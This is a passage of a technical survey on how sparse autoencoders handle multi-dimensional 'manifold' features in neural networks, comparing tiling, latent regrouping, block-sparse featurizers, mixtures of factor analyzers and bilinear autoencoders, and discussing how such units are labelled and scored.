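A feature that is either present or absent needs only one latent. If all features were like this, an autoencoder with $N$ latents would learn the $N$ most common ones. But extra latents can keep lowering the loss on a manifold feature. Suppose a manifold feature is present on 10% of tokens, and another latent would lower the loss on those tokens by 0.001. The expected reduction is 0.0001 per token, about the same as from learning a new feature that lowers the loss by 1 on one token in 10,000. Until that reduction shrinks, the autoencoder lowers its loss more by dividing the curve further than by learning a rarer feature.

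Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features learned grows in proportion to $N$. If it is smaller, the number grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. Even a single manifold can make an autoencoder find far fewer features than it has latents. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simply present or absent, and an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

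Whether this happens in practice depends on two unknown numbers. Michaud and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from how often the latents of *Gemma Scope* autoencoders are active. On a logarithmic plot of frequency against rank, the slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, which they take to suggest an $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.7. But their formula gives a slope of $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative. They also warn that absorption and tiling could distort these frequencies, so the estimate is weak whichever way the slope is converted to $\alpha$.

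To estimate $\beta$, Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on single artificial shapes. When all the points were the same distance from the origin, the loss could keep falling as latents were added, up to dozens for a circle and at least 10,000 for higher-dimensional spheres. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Varying distances are probably more realistic, since Engels and colleagues found that the circles in language models vary in size with intensity. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument that manifolds do not use up latents.

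The encoder may be the reason. A latent in a ReLU autoencoder needs a threshold to be active only on a narrow arc, and a fixed threshold gives a wider arc at greater distances from the origin. With a threshold of 0.9, the latent is active within 26 degrees of its direction at a distance of 1 and within 63 degrees at a distance of 2, but never at a distance of 0.5. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof avoids this problem by assuming the best possible code. A TopK encoder might largely avoid it too because, biases aside, doubling an activation doesn't change which latents have the largest values. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders on these shapes, so their reassuring result may not carry over to TopK.

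They also looked for direct signs of very fine tiling, which would leave many decoder directions almost parallel. In *Gemma Scope* autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, they found few latents with a very close neighbour. Some autoencoders had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined closely, these neighbours were never active. This makes it unlikely that a large share of latents crowds onto a few curves, but it doesn't rule out coarser tiling. If 32 latents were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours would have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but with seven latents it would be only 0.62.

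### Putting the latents back together

If an autoencoder has divided a curve among many latents, we can try to regroup them afterwards. Engels and colleagues found the circles in GPT-2 by grouping latents with similar decoder directions. This method can fail for both capture and tiling, because the axes of a captured manifold may be at right angles, and latents for opposite parts of a tiled circle point in nearly opposite directions.

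Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents are active together. They use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets made of many small parts that each point up or down. For each activation, let $s_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

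Each $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ are active together more often than the rest of the model would predict, negative if less often, and zero if there is no direct link between them. Suppose there are only two latents, each active on 1% of tokens. If they were independent, they would be active together on 0.01% of tokens, and the coupling would be 0. If they are active together on 0.5% of tokens, the coupling is 1.32, and if on 0.001%, it is −0.58.

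Couplings between latents are mostly positive when the latents capture a manifold, because they are active together, and mostly negative when they shatter it, because they are rarely active together. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by the size of their couplings, ignoring the sign, then use PCA to check that each group's values have a low-dimensional structure.

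The Ising couplings were compared with other measures on the top three latents for each of colours, days and temperature. The couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated the three groups most clearly. Similarity between decoder directions did not separate them, and neither did the correlation between the latents' values. The test is small, with only nine latents, all chosen using labelled data, and it gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure.

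When the researchers applied the method to a whole BatchTopK autoencoder without labels, it also recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. Another group, which they had not been looking for, tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

Bhalla and colleagues call such regrouping "a workaround, not a solution". Regrouping works best for capture and shattering, where the couplings within a group mostly have the same sign, but they found dilution in Llama. Latents that respond to parts of several concepts also blur the boundaries between groups.

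The method itself creates two further problems. First, two directly linked latents may not belong to one manifold. Separate latents for thunder and lightning would also have a positive coupling, because the two occur together. Second, exclusion is hard to detect when latents are rare. If two independent latents are each active on 0.1% of tokens, they should be active together on only about one token in a million, so it takes many millions of tokens to show that two such latents occur together less often than chance.

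### What the scores miss

If an autoencoder divides the weekday circle into seven latents, one for each day, each latent could get an accurate explanation and an excellent score. Suppose a second model has the same seven points in a random order, with Wednesday between Sunday and Friday. Its latents could be active on exactly the same text and so get the same explanations. Any score that depends only on when each latent is active would also be the same for both models, even though only the first represents the week as a cycle.

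Real latents overlap, which preserves some information about the order of the days. If the Wednesday latent is weakly active on Tuesday and Thursday, an explainer might detect the overlap, but only if its input includes more than the passages that activate the latent most strongly.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the research by Bhalla and colleagues, gives a real example from the temperature manifold, where one latent is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another has a label about extreme heat. Goodfire notes that such labels can be accurate locally but miss the overall structure. Someone who read these two labels in a list of thousands could not tell that the latents mark opposite ends of one scale.

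A latent that responds to years with the same last digit could get a misleading explanation. Suppose it responds to years ending in 7, and most of the passages shown to the explainer contain 2007 or 2017. The explainer could reasonably write "dates in the early twenty-first century". A judge using that explanation would identify most of the active passages, and random inactive passages might not expose the error, just as they might not for a "Wednesday" latent explained as "days of the week". To expose it reliably, the test would need inactive passages about nearby years, such as 2016 or 2018.

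The division also affects what happens when we change a latent. On the ideal circle, adding Wednesday's direction to the activation for Monday gives a point in Tuesday's direction, at 1.25 times the radius. The explanation "Wednesday" would be correct, but someone who used the latent to steer from Monday to Wednesday could get Tuesday instead.

Bhalla and colleagues also argue that tiling helps to explain why automated interpretability is difficult in general. In their view, latents that tile a manifold make sense only as a group, so an explainer that examines them one at a time will find no meaning or produce a false one. Their argument rests on the geometry, and they do not test it against interpretability scores. The weekday example also shows that tiling need not lower scores, since a circle shattered neatly into seven latents, one for each day, would produce seven excellent scores. If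 the argument is right, it should apply mainly to diluted features, whose latents have overlapping and irregular ranges.

The nearest evidence comes from Dalili and Mahdavi, who built an autoencoder whose units are blocks of directions, and it does not favour the simple claim that tiling is the main cause of low scores. If that claim were true, treating related directions as one unit should raise the scores. On GPT-2 small, however, their blocks scored 83.2% on the *SAEBench* interpretability test, while ordinary latents scored between 86.3% and 88.4%. This comparison is not a direct test, because a block may be harder to describe in a short phrase for reasons unrelated to tiling. A better test would take a single autoencoder, identify the latents that tile a known manifold, and compare their scores with those of equally common latents that represent single-direction features.

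## Autoencoders that use subspaces or regions as units

We can train a model whose units already have several dimensions, instead of regrouping latents after training. Goodfire doubts that regrouping is the most efficient way to find manifolds and has been working on new architectures for this. Researchers have proposed at least five methods. Three treat a block of directions as one unit, so a single unit could represent the whole weekday circle. The fourth divides activation space into regions, and the fifth uses quadratic latents.

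The three block methods represent whether a concept is present separately from where the activation lies on the concept's shape. They keep most blocks at zero, but every coordinate in an active block can take any value.

### Choosing blocks by their length

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, start from the additive mixture of manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues proposed, in which an activation is the sum of one point from each active shape. They add the assumption that each shape lies in a flat subspace with a small number of dimensions, $b$. Let the columns of $D_g$ be $b$ perpendicular directions that span the subspace of shape $g$, and let $z_g$ be a point's $b$ coordinates along them. If $S$ is the set of active shapes, then

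$$x = \sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g + \text{noise}$$

A curve that bends through ten directions therefore needs a block of ten, despite its low intrinsic dimension.

To work out which code best explains an activation, Fel and colleagues assume that each shape is active with probability $\pi$, independently of the others, and that the coordinates of an active shape are equally likely to be anywhere in a ball $B_R$ of radius $R$. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable code minimises

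$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|x - \sum_g D_g z_g\Big\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\text{vol}(B_R)\Big)$$

Each active block adds the same penalty $\lambda$, wherever in the block the point lies. The penalty is higher if shapes are rarely active. It also depends on the volume of the ball, which grows with the number of dimensions unless $R$ is small, so a larger block usually has to explain more of the activation to be worth using.

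Fel and colleagues offer three approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers, because finding the exact minimum would mean searching through a vast number of combinations of blocks. All three select active blocks by the length of each block's coordinate vector, $\|z_g\|$, because the choice of axes within a subspace is arbitrary and does not affect length. If we rotate the axes of the weekday plane, both coordinates of each day change, but its distance from the centre does not.

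The three versions compute the code as follows:

$$z = \begin{cases} \Pi_k(Wx + c) & \text{vanilla} \\ \Pi_k(\gamma D^\top x), \quad D_g^\top D_g = I & \text{Grassmannian} \\ \text{sh}_\theta(Wx + c) & \text{group lasso} \end{cases}$$

In the first two, $\Pi_k$ keeps the $k$ longest blocks and sets the rest to zero, much as a TopK autoencoder does with single latents. The vanilla version learns the encoder weights $W$ and the decoder directions $D$ separately. The Grassmannian version uses the same directions for both, keeps those within a block perpendicular, and learns one number $\gamma$ to correct the overall scale. The directions can drift during training and be made perpendicular again every 20 steps.

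The group lasso version takes its name from a method that Yuan and Lin introduced in statistics in 2006. It shortens every block by a threshold $\theta$, which it learns separately for each block, and removes those that are already shorter:

$$\text{sh}_\theta(z)_g = \max\Big(1 - \frac{\theta}{\|z_g\|},\ 0\Big)\, z_g$$

Its loss also includes a penalty on the total length of all the blocks. Suppose an activation gives three blocks the following coordinates:

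| Block | Coordinates | Length | Keeping the two longest | Shortening by 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | (0.6, −0.8) | 1.00 | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.15, −0.20) |
| Temperature | (0.9, 0) | 0.90 | (0.9, 0) | (0.15, 0) |
| Colour | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Temperature has the largest single coordinate, but the weekday block has the largest norm, so it would stay active if only one block could. Scaling the weekday block down reduces its strength without changing its angle, so it still represents the same day.

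The group penalty also removes the incentive for tiling that an L1 penalty creates. On a circle of radius 1, the activation vector of a block that spans the plane has length 1 at every point, so adding more directions would not lower the penalty.

None of the three versions applies a ReLU to individual coordinates. A ReLU would prevent negative coordinates, so a two-dimensional block with perpendicular directions would cover only a quarter of the plane and miss most of the weekday circle.

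A block specifies a subspace but not the shape inside it. The loss would be just as low if the points filled a disc or formed two crossing lines. We see the circle only when we plot the coordinates of many activations, as the next section describes. A block could also contain separate features. For example, if thunder and lightning often occur together, placing their two directions in one block would free one of the $k$ active blocks for something else.

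### Adapting the number of dimensions

Concepts differ in how many dimensions they need, but blocks are usually all the same size. A block that is too small can't represent the whole concept, and one that is too large has extra directions that may represent something else. Dalili and Mahdavi address this with a penalty that encourages each block to use only the directions it needs.

Their subspace-aware autoencoder selects blocks in the same way as the vanilla version above. The encoder computes coordinates $E_g x$ for each block, and a rule called top-$s$ gating keeps the $s$ longest. For GPT-2 small, they used 4,096 blocks of six directions each, with 20 blocks and therefore 120 coordinates active on each token. The loss is

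$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|x - \sum_{g\ \text{active}} D_g E_g x\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_g \|D_g E_g\|_*$$

The matrix $D_g E_g$ turns an activation into the block's contribution to the reconstruction. Its singular values measure how strongly the block passes on each independent direction, and the nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is their sum. A six-direction block that copies a plane exactly has singular values 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so its nuclear norm is 2, compared with 6 for a block that copies all six directions.

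We can see how the penalty removes directions in a simple case, where one block handles a single feature. If the feature has variance $v$ along some direction, the best singular value for that direction is

$$\max\Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{2v},\ 0\Big)$$

The block drops any direction with a variance of $\lambda/2$ or less and shrinks the directions it keeps. For a circle of radius 1, the variance is 0.5 along each axis, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the reconstructed circle has a radius of 0.9. The penalty is closely related to ordinary weight decay, because the nuclear norm is the smallest value of $\frac{1}{2}(\|D_g\|_F^2 + \|E_g\|_F^2)$ among all pairs of matrices with the same product, where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries.

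Dalili and Mahdavi tested the penalty on synthetic activations with known subspaces. They measured each block's effective rank, which estimates how many directions the block uses. With the penalty, the effective rank fell from 7.1 to 4.2 for blocks matched to one-dimensional features, and was 7.9 for blocks matched to eight-dimensional features. The penalty therefore separates small features from large ones, but blocks for one-dimensional features still use far more than one direction.

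It also discourages an autoencoder from splitting one feature between blocks. For the circle of radius 1 with $\lambda = 0.1$, the lowest loss with one block is 0.19. If two blocks each covered two opposite quarters of the circle, both would still need two directions, and the loss would be about 0.33. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version for a feature spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in $d$ dimensions. They assume that only one block can be active, that the block has at least $d$ directions, and that $\lambda$ is between 0 and $t^2/d$. Every solution with the lowest loss then sends almost all of the activations to a single block, which recovers the feature's subspace.

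The proof covers one feature at a time, and it concerns the best possible solution, not the one that training reaches. With several features in the same activation, the encoder must also choose the right blocks. An existing theorem guarantees that a step-by-step search can do this if the subspaces are already known, there is no noise, and

$$s < \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\Big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the largest cosine similarity between any direction in one feature's subspace and any direction in another's. With 20 active blocks, the condition requires $\mu$ to be below 0.026. But two random directions in the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 small typically have a similarity of about 0.036, so the condition probably fails for the GPT-2 autoencoder. Recovery may still be possible, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

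Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that subspaces take less data to learn. If 16 directions cover a circle and each sample uses only one of them, then by their bound it takes at least 86 samples to have a 95% chance of using every direction. Without noise, two points on the circle determine its plane unless they are identical or opposite. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 300 million tokens Dalili and Mahdavi used for GPT-2, so the saving would matter mainly for rare or high-dimensional features.

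### Regions with a centre and local coordinates

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a statistical method from the 1990s called a mixture of factor analyzers. It assumes that activations form clusters and that a few directions capture most of the variation within each cluster. Each region $i$ has a centroid $\mu_i$, which is a point in activation space, and its own set of local directions, the columns of $W_i$. An activation from that region has the form

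$$x = \mu_i + W_i z + \varepsilon$$

The local coordinates $z$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are both Gaussian, and the noise is independent for each number in the activation. Each region is therefore a cloud stretched along its local directions. One region that Shafran and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B is centred on the token "National", and its local directions reflect the context in which the word appears.

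Unlike an autoencoder, the mixture does not learn by reducing reconstruction error. Training adjusts the centroids, directions, noise and weights $\pi_i$ to make the observed activations as probable as possible under

$$p(x) = \sum_i \pi_i\, p(x \mid i)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the overall share of activations that come from region $i$. Shafran and colleagues first grouped 4 million activations into clusters to place the centroids, then trained on 100 million activations. They fitted mixtures of about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten local directions each, to two layers of Llama 3.1 8B and two of Gemma 2 2B.

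For a given activation, the model calculates the probability that it came from each region, which is called the region's responsibility:

$$r_i(x) = \frac{\pi_i\, p(x \mid i)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p(x \mid j)}$$

Suppose $\pi_i\, p(x \mid i)$ is 0.006 for a region around Wednesday, 0.002 for one around Thursday, and almost zero for all the others. The responsibilities are then 0.75 and 0.25. The model estimates local coordinates $\hat{z}_i$ within each region and combines the results:

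$$\hat{x} = \sum_i r_i(x)\,(\mu_i + W_i \hat{z}_i)$$

Because a region is a location, an activation's length matters as well as its direction. Doubling an activation would mostly just double the values in an ordinary sparse code, but in the mixture it could move the activation into a different region.

Regions suit shapes that bend through many dimensions better than blocks do. A block must span the whole subspace that contains such a shape, while a mixture can cover the shape with small, nearly flat pieces. On a circle of radius 1, seven regions with one local direction each could come within 0.05 of every point, whereas 32 non-negative latents used one at a time come only within 0.1.

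The drawback is that a mixture can split a concept across several units, much as an ordinary autoencoder does when it tiles a curve. Shafran and colleagues found that neighbouring regions often have related meanings, and suggest that a broad concept such as emotions may correspond to a group of nearby regions. We would again have to regroup the units after training to see such a concept as a whole.

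### A sum of shapes or a choice between regions

The block methods and the mixture make different assumptions about how two concepts combine in an activation. Suppose the activation for "It was freezing on Wednesday" is $w + t$, where $w$ is a point on the weekday circle, $t$ is a point on a temperature curve, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. A block method can activate a block for each and reconstruct the sum exactly.

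Now suppose a mixture has one region for weekdays and one for temperatures. Its responsibilities must add up to 1, so the best reconstruction it can return is the average $\frac{1}{2}w + \frac{1}{2}t$. This has the right direction but half the right length, so the error is a quarter of the activation's squared length. Using only one of the regions would increase the error to half the squared length.

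The responsibilities also have a different meaning from the values in a sparse code. If two regions each have a responsibility of 0.5, the activation is equally likely to have come from either one. The values can't mean that both concepts are present. As Fel and colleagues explain, the mixture assumes that each activation has exactly one active factor, so it can generate points from any of its subspaces but not sums of points from different ones.

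A mixture could get around this with a separate region for freezing Wednesdays, centred near $w + t$. But it would need a region for every such combination. If any four of 128 shapes can be active at once, that means about 10.7 million regions, while a block method needs only 128 blocks.

Whether a sum or a mixture is the better assumption depends on how the network arranges its activations. Each layer of a language model adds its output to the residual stream, which makes a sum plausible but doesn't show that concepts combine this way. If certain combinations are very common and the rest are very rare, activations could still form clusters that a mixture might describe well.

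### SMixAE and bilinear autoencoders

Francel introduced SMixAE, another block method, in 2026 to find manifolds in language models. According to Fel and colleagues, its encoder passes the activation through a LeakyReLU, a non-linearity that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. It then divides the result among units called experts, and each expert compresses its share into a few coordinates. SMixAE keeps the experts whose coordinate vectors are longest, but it chooses them across a whole batch of activations, so some activations can use more experts than others. Each expert has its own decoding step, followed by one that all the experts share. Despite its name, SMixAE is closer to the block methods than to the mixture of factor analyzers, because it can add up the contributions of several experts.

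Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, take a different approach. They multiply two weighted sums of the activation to get the value of each latent:

$$f_j = (l_j \cdot x)(r_j \cdot x)$$

The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the products of all pairs of numbers in $x$, instead of $x$ itself. This assumes that quadratic equations can describe the structures of interest, as they can spheres, cones and paraboloids. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are coordinates in the plane of the weekday circle, one latent could be $x_1^2$ and another $x_2^2$. Their sum is the squared distance from the centre, which is the same at every point on the circle.

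To find latents that belong together, Dooms and Gauderis add a bottleneck, which in their main experiments compresses about 16,000 latents into about 2,000 numbers. If $X$ is the list of all products, $B$ the encoder and $M$ the bottleneck, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{X} = B^\top M^\top M B X$$

The matrix $M^\top M$ shows which latents interact. For a promising latent, Dooms and Gauderis combine the ten latents that interact with it most strongly into one quadratic expression. An eigendecomposition of this expression gives its three most important directions. Dooms and Gauderis need only the weights to find the subspace these directions span, but they need inputs to plot the shape within it.

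A quadratic latent can't distinguish an activation $x$ from $-x$, because both give the same products. If the weekdays lie on a circle centred on the origin, a latent that reads only from the circle's plane would therefore have the same value for Monday as for the opposite point, between Thursday and Friday. The latents also have no sharp threshold, so a sparsity penalty makes most of their values small but rarely exactly zero.

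### A test with known shapes

Fel and colleagues compared the methods on synthetic data. They created 128 shapes in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and the rest were circles, discs, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, helices and rolled-up sheets. The shapes' subspaces had about 237 dimensions in total, so they had to overlap. Fel and colleagues made each activation by adding together one random point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, with no noise. They rescaled the shapes to the same average size so that large ones would not dominate training.

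They trained each method on 300,000 activations, using the best settings they found for it, and tested it on 100,000 others. To score a shape, they picked the unit whose activity best predicted when the shape was present, then measured how much of the variance in the shape's contribution that unit alone could reconstruct. A perfect unit would score 1, but the practical maximum was 0.99, the score of a direct calculation that was given the correct subspaces and told which shapes were active.

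A single latent in the TopK autoencoder cannot reconstruct a two-dimensional shape, so the autoencoder's score uses as many latents as the shape's subspace has dimensions. The table shows the average score over all shapes.

| Method | Variance recovered per unit | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers (three versions) | 0.93 to 0.97 | not needed |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.53 | no repair tested |
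| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The repairs make the other two multi-dimensional methods more like block-sparse featurizers. Francel had already reported that the original SMixAE fails on this task. Fel and colleagues removed its LeakyReLU and selected the longest blocks separately for each activation. For the mixture, they kept the local directions it had learned but stopped using its responsibilities. Instead, they selected the subspaces that best fitted each activation and solved for all the coordinates together, sometimes with brief further training.

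The mixture's large improvement suggests that it had found many of the right subspaces but combined them in the wrong way for these data. However, the repaired version no longer follows the statistical model behind the mixture, and Fel and colleagues describe it as a heuristic.

The score for the TopK autoencoder is harder to interpret. One latent should be enough for a line segment, and half of the shapes were segments. An average of 0.53 could therefore mean good results on the segments and very poor ones on the curved shapes, or mediocre results on both. The score also gives no credit for tiling, so an autoencoder that covered a circle accurately with ten latents would lose points because only two of them would count. This suits a test of whether one small unit captures each shape, but the score does not measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs the whole activation. This TopK autoencoder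 could also use negative values, so it needed only two latents to capture a circle. An ordinary autoencoder would need three and might have scored lower.

Fel and colleagues designed the test themselves, and its data followed the assumption behind their method. Every activation was a sum of points from a few shapes, and no shape needed more than three dimensions. The vanilla version did best with four active blocks, the same as the number of active shapes, and four directions per block. The shapes were also equally common and independent of each other, which is probably not true of concepts in a real network.

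The high scores still show that a single encoder pass can find overlapping subspaces when the assumption holds. The mixture's low score is much weaker evidence about its value in practice, because the data violated its main assumption every time. Even with all its regions combined, it explained only about 47% of the variance in the activations. If each activation had come from one of many separate regions, the methods might have ranked in the opposite order.

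Fel and colleagues call the sum of shapes a hypothesis about real networks. They developed their featurizers mainly on image models, and they suspect that blocks would fit language or video poorly, because the structure there may be hierarchical or change over time. The other four methods were developed on language models, so the ranking in this test may not carry over to them.

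## How a multi-dimensional feature can be read, labelled and scored

A block gives each activation several coordinates, and a region gives it a responsibility and local coordinates. To explain either kind of unit, we first have to decide which of these numbers to read and whether each one means anything on its own.

### Presence and position

Fel and colleagues take two readings from each block. The length of its coordinate vector, $\|z_g\|$, shows how strongly the concept is present, and we can treat this length like the value of an ordinary latent. The block's contribution to the reconstruction, $m_g = D_g z_g$, shows where on the concept's shape the activation lies.

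For image models, the readings can be shown as two overlays on the image. One is a single-colour heatmap of the contribution's length. The other converts the contribution's three main coordinates into amounts of red, green and blue, so that patches with similar coordinates get similar colours. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, describes a block in the image model DINOv3 that is active on arches. A heatmap would show only that an arch is there, but the colour overlay also distinguishes its parts, shading smoothly from red at the bottom to green at the top on both viaducts and churches.

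The length can also encode a quantity. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models under a moving simulated sun, then ranked DINOv3 blocks by how closely their contributions followed the lighting. Two blocks stood out, one for the sunlight reaching the object and one for cast shadows. The length of the sunlight block rose and fell with the true brightness at every sun height they tested. A small length can therefore mean dim light, not just weak evidence that the concept is present, and the block's explanation should include that.

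Regions similarly have two readings, which are the region an activation belongs to and where it lies within that region. Shafran and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B uses both. They selected the parts of a mixture that seemed to hold a given piece of information, changed them, and checked whether the model's answers changed as intended. When they could select only centroids, not local directions, accuracy on the continent, country and language of a place changed by about one point at most. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where the information is the position of the right answer in the list, fell from 80% to 39%.

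### Why the axes are arbitrary

A block's coordinates depend on its axes, and training does not determine those. Let $Q$ be any rotation of the coordinates. Since $Q^\top Q = I$,

$$D_g z_g = (D_g Q^\top)(Q z_g)$$

Two autoencoders whose blocks differ only by a rotation therefore make the same contribution for every activation. Their blocks also have the same lengths, so the same blocks become active, and the loss does not favour either autoencoder. If the first axis of one autoencoder's weekday block points at Monday, Wednesday's coordinates are (−0.22, 0.97). In another autoencoder with the same plane but with axes turned by 40 degrees, they are (0.46, 0.89). An explanation of the first coordinate in one autoencoder would not apply to the other, but Wednesday's distance from Tuesday is the same in both.

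Fel and colleagues adopt the convention of taking the axes from a PCA of the block's contributions. This makes the axes reproducible but not meaningful. On the weekday circle, for example, if all seven days are equally common, the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA doesn't single out any axis. If Monday is twice as common as each of the other days, the first axis points at Monday, with a variance of 0.55 against 0.44 for the second. If Thursday is the common one instead, the first axis points at Thursday, so a label for that axis would only name the most frequent day in the sample.

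Fel and colleagues had the same difficulty with SDXL, a model that generates images from text. They fitted a flat grid to a block for hats and generated an image for each point. Neighbouring hats looked alike, and the brim and crown changed smoothly across the grid, but its axes had no clear meaning. They consider this natural, because two interpretable axes would be two single-direction features. Coordinates that aren't straight axes, such as the angle around the weekday circle, can still be meaningful.

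### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

A block is easiest to read when we know the concept's true values, as we do for curves, which researchers can draw at any angle. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. These neurons leave gaps in the range of orientations, and in 2024 Gorton found sparse autoencoder latents that fill most of them. Each neuron or latent covers part of the range, whereas Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with 16 directions per block and found a single block that is active at every orientation.

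To see how this block represents orientation, they drew synthetic curves at orientations $\theta$ all the way round and recorded the block's contribution $m(\theta)$. A full turn brings the curve back to where it started, so the contribution traces a closed loop. Any such loop is a sum of waves:

$$m(\theta) = \bar{m} + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \left(a_\omega \cos \omega\theta + b_\omega \sin \omega\theta\right)$$

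Here $\bar{m}$ is the average contribution, and the vectors $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ span a plane. As the drawn curve turns once, the contribution goes around $\omega$ times within that plane. Each wave, or Fourier mode, has a share of the variance proportional to $\|a_\omega\|^2 + \|b_\omega\|^2$. The table compares the block with the network's response to the same curves.

| Mode | Orientations with the same position | Share in the block | Share in the network |
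|---|---|---|---|
| $\omega = 1$ | none | 59% | 44% |
| $\omega = 2$ | half a turn apart | 18% | 26% |
| $\omega = 3$ | a third of a turn apart | 12% | 17% |
| $\omega = 4$ | a quarter of a turn apart | 7% | 7% |

The position in the first plane is enough to determine the orientation. An arch and the same arch upside down are at opposite points in that plane but at the same point in the second. Fel and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding by Olah and colleagues that some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees. Such neurons would be responding to the second mode.

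The shape is therefore more complicated than a circle. One number still locates any point on it, but the first three modes alone need six directions. The higher modes make it easier to distinguish similar orientations, because turning the curve by 10 degrees moves the contribution by 10 degrees in the first plane and 30 degrees in the third.

Waves can describe any loop, including one distorted by noise, so finding higher modes proves little without a control. Fel and colleagues kept the first mode of the block's input, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total strength, and passed the result through the block. The second and third modes then each held about 0.04% of the variance, so neither noise nor the block itself can account for the 18% and 12% measured earlier.

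But the control doesn't show that the modes are separate features. Fel and colleagues call them "symmetries the model has learned" in their plain-language account, but the modes could also result from narrow tuning. If a neuron responds only to a narrow range of orientations, it takes several waves to describe its peak. A ring of such neurons would therefore produce higher modes even if no part of the network used the symmetries. The neurons that repeat every 180 degrees are better evidence that the second mode has a role of its own. The choice to stop at three modes is also partly a matter of judgment, because the fourth is more than half as strong as the third.

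### Labelling local directions from examples

This analysis depended on knowing which quantity to vary. When we don't know what a unit means, we have to work from the inputs that activate it, as we do for an ordinary latent. Shafran and colleagues devised a way to do this for the regions and local directions of their mixtures, using GPT-5-mini to write the labels.

For each region, the model receives 25 passages that are highly probable under that region. It classifies the region as narrow, usually because the same token or phrase recurs, or broad, because the passages cover several varieties of one theme. For each local direction, it receives the 12 passages with the highest coordinates and the 12 with the lowest. Because the sign of a direction is arbitrary, it labels each end separately as semantic, syntactic or without a pattern. The instructions for human annotators suggest imagining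 a paraphrase of the text. The pattern is semantic if the paraphrase would still belong with the other passages, as with texts about sports teams, and syntactic if it would not, as with tokens that follow an opening quotation mark.

The sample size is unclear, so the precision of the resulting percentages is too. The paper reports 250 regions from each of the 12 mixtures and 600 in total, but 250 from each would make 3,000, and a total of 600 would mean 50 from each. Overall, regions were mostly narrow in Gemma and mostly broad in Llama, and local directions were more often semantic when the mixture had more regions.

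Shafran and colleagues compared the model's labels with those of three human annotators, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, so a score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On 29 regions, all the annotators and the model agreed perfectly. On 58 local directions, labelled by graduate and doctoral students, the score averaged 0.29 between two people and 0.44 between the model and a person. When one person at a time was left out, the model agreed with the remaining people significantly better than the omitted person did, in all three cases. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the model can replace a human annotator. That seems fair, but the people agreed so little with each other that matching them is a low standard. Their low agreement also suggests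 that directions within a region are much harder to label than the region as a whole.

Agreement on the category also does not test the description. Suppose a region contained the weekday circle, with one local direction pointing at Monday and the other at right angles to it. The first would have Monday at one end and Thursday or Friday at the other, and the second would run from midweek to the weekend. If training had turned the axes by 40 degrees, the descriptions would change, but "semantic" would still be correct for all four ends. No pair of descriptions would give the order of the days.

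A direction can also be labelled by its effect on the model's output. Shafran and colleagues found a region for film and television genres in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation towards the region's centroid made words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely. Adding one local direction made "fantasy", "tale" and "RPG" more likely, and adding another did the same for "detective", "espionage" and "spy". They offer these only as examples, and warn that a single local direction need not match the main way activations in the region vary.

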